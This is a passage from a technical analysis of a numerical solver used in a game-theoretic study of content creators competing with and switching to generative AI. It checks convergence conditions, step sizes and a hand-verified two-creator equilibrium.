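| Result | Convergence as the number of rounds goes to infinity | The profile when the gradient is small, or after 1,000 rounds |

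Exact gradients make the problem easier, but the theorem still covers only shrinking steps. With constant steps, the players can stay on an orbit instead of converging, even in a strictly monotone game. The constant step and the unbounded gradients are more serious problems than the missing upper limit on effort, which is easy to fix because very large efforts always lose money.

The theorem for exact gradients and shrinking steps would fit better. It would cover the solver if it were modified to keep every quantity between a positive minimum and a suitable maximum, provided that the equilibrium lies within these limits. For constant steps, one could calculate a modulus m and a Lipschitz constant L on the same range, as Sonin and colleagues do for their investment game. But with the default parameters and limits of 0.1 and 27, this would guarantee convergence only for step sizes below about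 0.000003.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust the solver's answers. They may still be correct, so we have to look at the runs themselves.

### The first step at the default parameters

By default, ten creators compete on one topic with μ = 100, α = 1, β = 0.5 and ζ = 0.9. Creator i's costs are c_i x_i^1.5, where c_i is drawn at random between 1 and 10. The initial total is 1, so G = 2 and G' = 1.4, and creator i's gradient is

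v_i = 100 × (1/2 − 0.1 × 1.4/4) − 1.5c_i√0.1 = 46.5 − 0.47c_i.

The gradients therefore lie between 41.8 and 46.0. A step of 0.05 moves every creator from 0.1 to between 2.2 and 2.4, so total content grows more than twentyfold in one round. With costs of 1, 2, …, 10, the run begins as follows:

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator with cost 1 | 0.1 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 7.17 |
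| Creator with cost 5 | 0.1 | 2.31 | 1.95 | 0.68 |
| Creator with cost 10 | 0.1 | 2.19 | 1.29 | 0.18 |
| Total of all ten | 1 | 22.9 | 18.9 | 15.3 |

The jump does no lasting harm here. Creators with high costs overshoot and then cut back, while the creator with the lowest cost keeps growing. If every creator started at 0.0001, the first gradients would be about 2,800, and every creator would jump to about 141. The creator with the lowest cost would then need more than 200 rounds to return from there.

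### What rescues the run

First, equilibrium efforts are bounded, by the same argument as in the Tullock contest. A creator who makes x units earns at most μx^(1−ζ) from the audience, whatever the others do, so a best response cannot exceed

(μ/c_i)^(1/(ρ + ζ − 1)),

where ρ is the exponent of the cost function. At the default parameters this is 26.8 for a creator with cost 1 and 5.2 for one with cost 10. An upper limit of 27 would remove no best response. A run that never exceeds the limit is the same with or without it, so the code does not need to impose one.

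Second, the equilibrium is in the interior. If costs are separate for each topic and have an exponent above 1, the first unit of content costs almost nothing, while its marginal revenue is μ/G(s). Every creator is therefore active and has a gradient of exactly zero at equilibrium, as Yao and colleagues prove for games with one topic. The raw-gradient stopping rule can then work. With linear costs, which their model also allows, some creators may be idle and the rule's condition may never be met.

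Third, profiles near the equilibrium converge to it at this step size. With costs of 1 to 10, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at equilibrium are real and lie between about −18.5 and −0.65. The method converges locally with any constant step size below 2/18.5, or about 0.108, so 0.05 is small enough. Each round reduces the slowest-shrinking part of the error by about 3%, and the gradient norm should fall below 0.0001 after roughly 300 rounds.

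The eigenvalues prove convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium. They don't prove that the run starting at 0.1 gets close enough, but a small final gradient would confirm that it does, because the game is strictly monotone and its costs are strictly convex.

### Where the default settings fail

The same settings do not work for every market in the experiments. Yao and colleagues plot total human content for 5 to 100 creators and for μ from 10 to 1,000. In the most crowded case, with 100 creators and μ = 10, the equilibrium total is about 6.6 if costs are spread evenly between 1 and 10, and a creator with cost 10 makes only about 0.007 units.

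This creator's marginal cost is 15√x, which is very steep near zero. At the equilibrium action of 0.007, its slope is about 90, so the equilibrium is stable only if the step size is below about 0.022. With a step size of 0.05, nearby iterates move away from the equilibrium. If the others stay at their equilibrium actions, the creator alternates between 0 and about 0.062 forever.

More than a third of the creators have costs high enough for this to happen. They supply only about 6% of the equilibrium total, but because everyone starts at 0.1, they all jump in the same rounds. Total content goes from 10 to 3.4, then 10.6, then 4.0. Unless Yao and colleagues used a smaller step here, the point they plot for this market does not show an equilibrium. For 100 creators and μ = 1,000, the corresponding slope is only about 16, and the default step is small enough near the equilibrium.

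The raw-gradient rule fails in another experiment, where ten creators divide their effort among five topics with μ = 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10. Each creator's cost now depends on their total effort, c_i(Σ_k x_ik)^1.5, so the first unit on a new topic adds as much cost as one more unit on any other topic, instead of almost none. With c_i from 1 to 10 and the default exponents, the creators with the highest c_i make nothing on the smallest topic. For the creator with c_i = 10, the gradient there is around −0.05 at equilibrium. The gradient norm therefore stays far above the tolerance of 0.0001, and the solver runs for all 1,000 rounds even if it has already found the equilibrium.

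### A published answer that can be checked by hand

An appendix to the paper contains a small game with a closed form. Two creators compete on two topics without AI, with ζ = 1, μ = (3, 2) and costs of 7(x_i1 + x_i2)². Yao and colleagues report that the solver gives an equilibrium of (0.179, 0.120) for both creators.

To check this, let both creators make x_k units on topic k, and let X = x_1 + x_2. The gradient for each topic is μ_k/(4x_k) − 14X. Setting it to zero gives x_k = μ_k/(56X). Adding the two topics gives X² = 5/56, so X = 0.2988 and the quantities are 0.1793 and 0.1195. Each creator earns 2.5 − 7 × 5/56 = 1.875, which matches the payoff Yao and colleagues report.

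The answer is therefore right, but the default step size cannot have produced it. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at this equilibrium are −28 and −58.3, each occurring twice, so constant steps must be below 2/58.3, or about 0.034. From the default start, the run with a step of 0.05 breaks down almost at once:

| Round | Step 0.05 | Step 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| 1 | (0.335, 0.210) | (0.194, 0.144) |
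| 2 | (0.065, 0) | (0.177, 0.119) |
| 3 | Division by zero | (0.179, 0.120) |

With the longer step, both creators abandon the second topic in round 2, so the next gradient is 0/0. With a step of 0.02, the result matches the closed form to three decimals after three rounds. Yao and colleagues presumably used a smaller step or another method here. Their published equilibrium isn't wrong just because the default step fails and the theorem is missing.

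### When creators can switch to AI

In a second version of the model, each creator can use AI instead of making content. AI costs nothing, but its output depends on how much the remaining human creators make. The choice between AI and human effort is discrete, so the action sets are no longer convex and an equilibrium may not exist.

Yao and colleagues prove this with the two-creator game above, adding AI with α = 0.25 and β = 0.5. If both creators make their own content, each earns 1.875 but could earn 1.953 by switching to AI. If creator 1 uses AI, creator 2's best response is to cut back to (0.124, 0.085). Creator 1's AI then has less to learn from, and creator 1 earns 2.168 but could earn 2.316 by switching to human effort of (0.176, 0.118). After that switch, creator 2 earns more by using AI, 1.962 instead of 1.894. The creators have swapped roles, and the cycle continues. The gains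 from switching are at least 0.068, far larger than the rounding errors in the reported efforts.

In the remaining case, both creators use AI, so nobody makes human content and the payoff formula gives 0/0. Yao and colleagues treat the payoffs as negative, which rules this case out. It would be ruled out even if the creators split the whole audience and earned 2.5 each, because one of them could earn 2.53 by making (0.124, 0.085) units.

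For markets with one topic, Yao and colleagues put an outer loop around the solver:

1. Solve the game with no creator using AI.
2. Ask whether the human creator with the highest cost would gain by switching to AI.
3. If so, switch that creator and solve the game again for the remaining human creators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a creator prefers not to switch.

The paper proves that an equilibrium of this form exists if β is at least 2ζ − 1. At the default ζ of 0.9, β must therefore be at least 0.8, but its default is 0.5, and the experiments on switching vary it from 0.1 to 0.9. When β is below 0.8 at this ζ, the theorem does not guarantee that the loop ends at an equilibrium. One would have to check separately that no creator who switched to AI wants to switch back.

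A second outer loop searches for other equilibria by checking the creators in random order. Whenever a creator would gain by switching in either direction, the loop makes the switch and solves the game again for the other human creators. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the loop is not guaranteed to end, although it always ended within 5,000 iterations in their experiments. It could never end correctly in the two-creator game above, because that game has no equilibrium.

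They also state that if the loop ends, the result must be an equilibrium. This holds only if the inner solver has converged. For creators who use AI, the final check compares their payoff with that of the best human effort. But for human creators it tests only a switch to AI, not a different amount of human effort. If the inner solver stopped while still oscillating, the check could accept a profile in which human creators would still gain by changing how much they make. Calculating each human creator's best effort as well would prevent this error, and with one topic it requires maximising only a concave function of one variable per creator.
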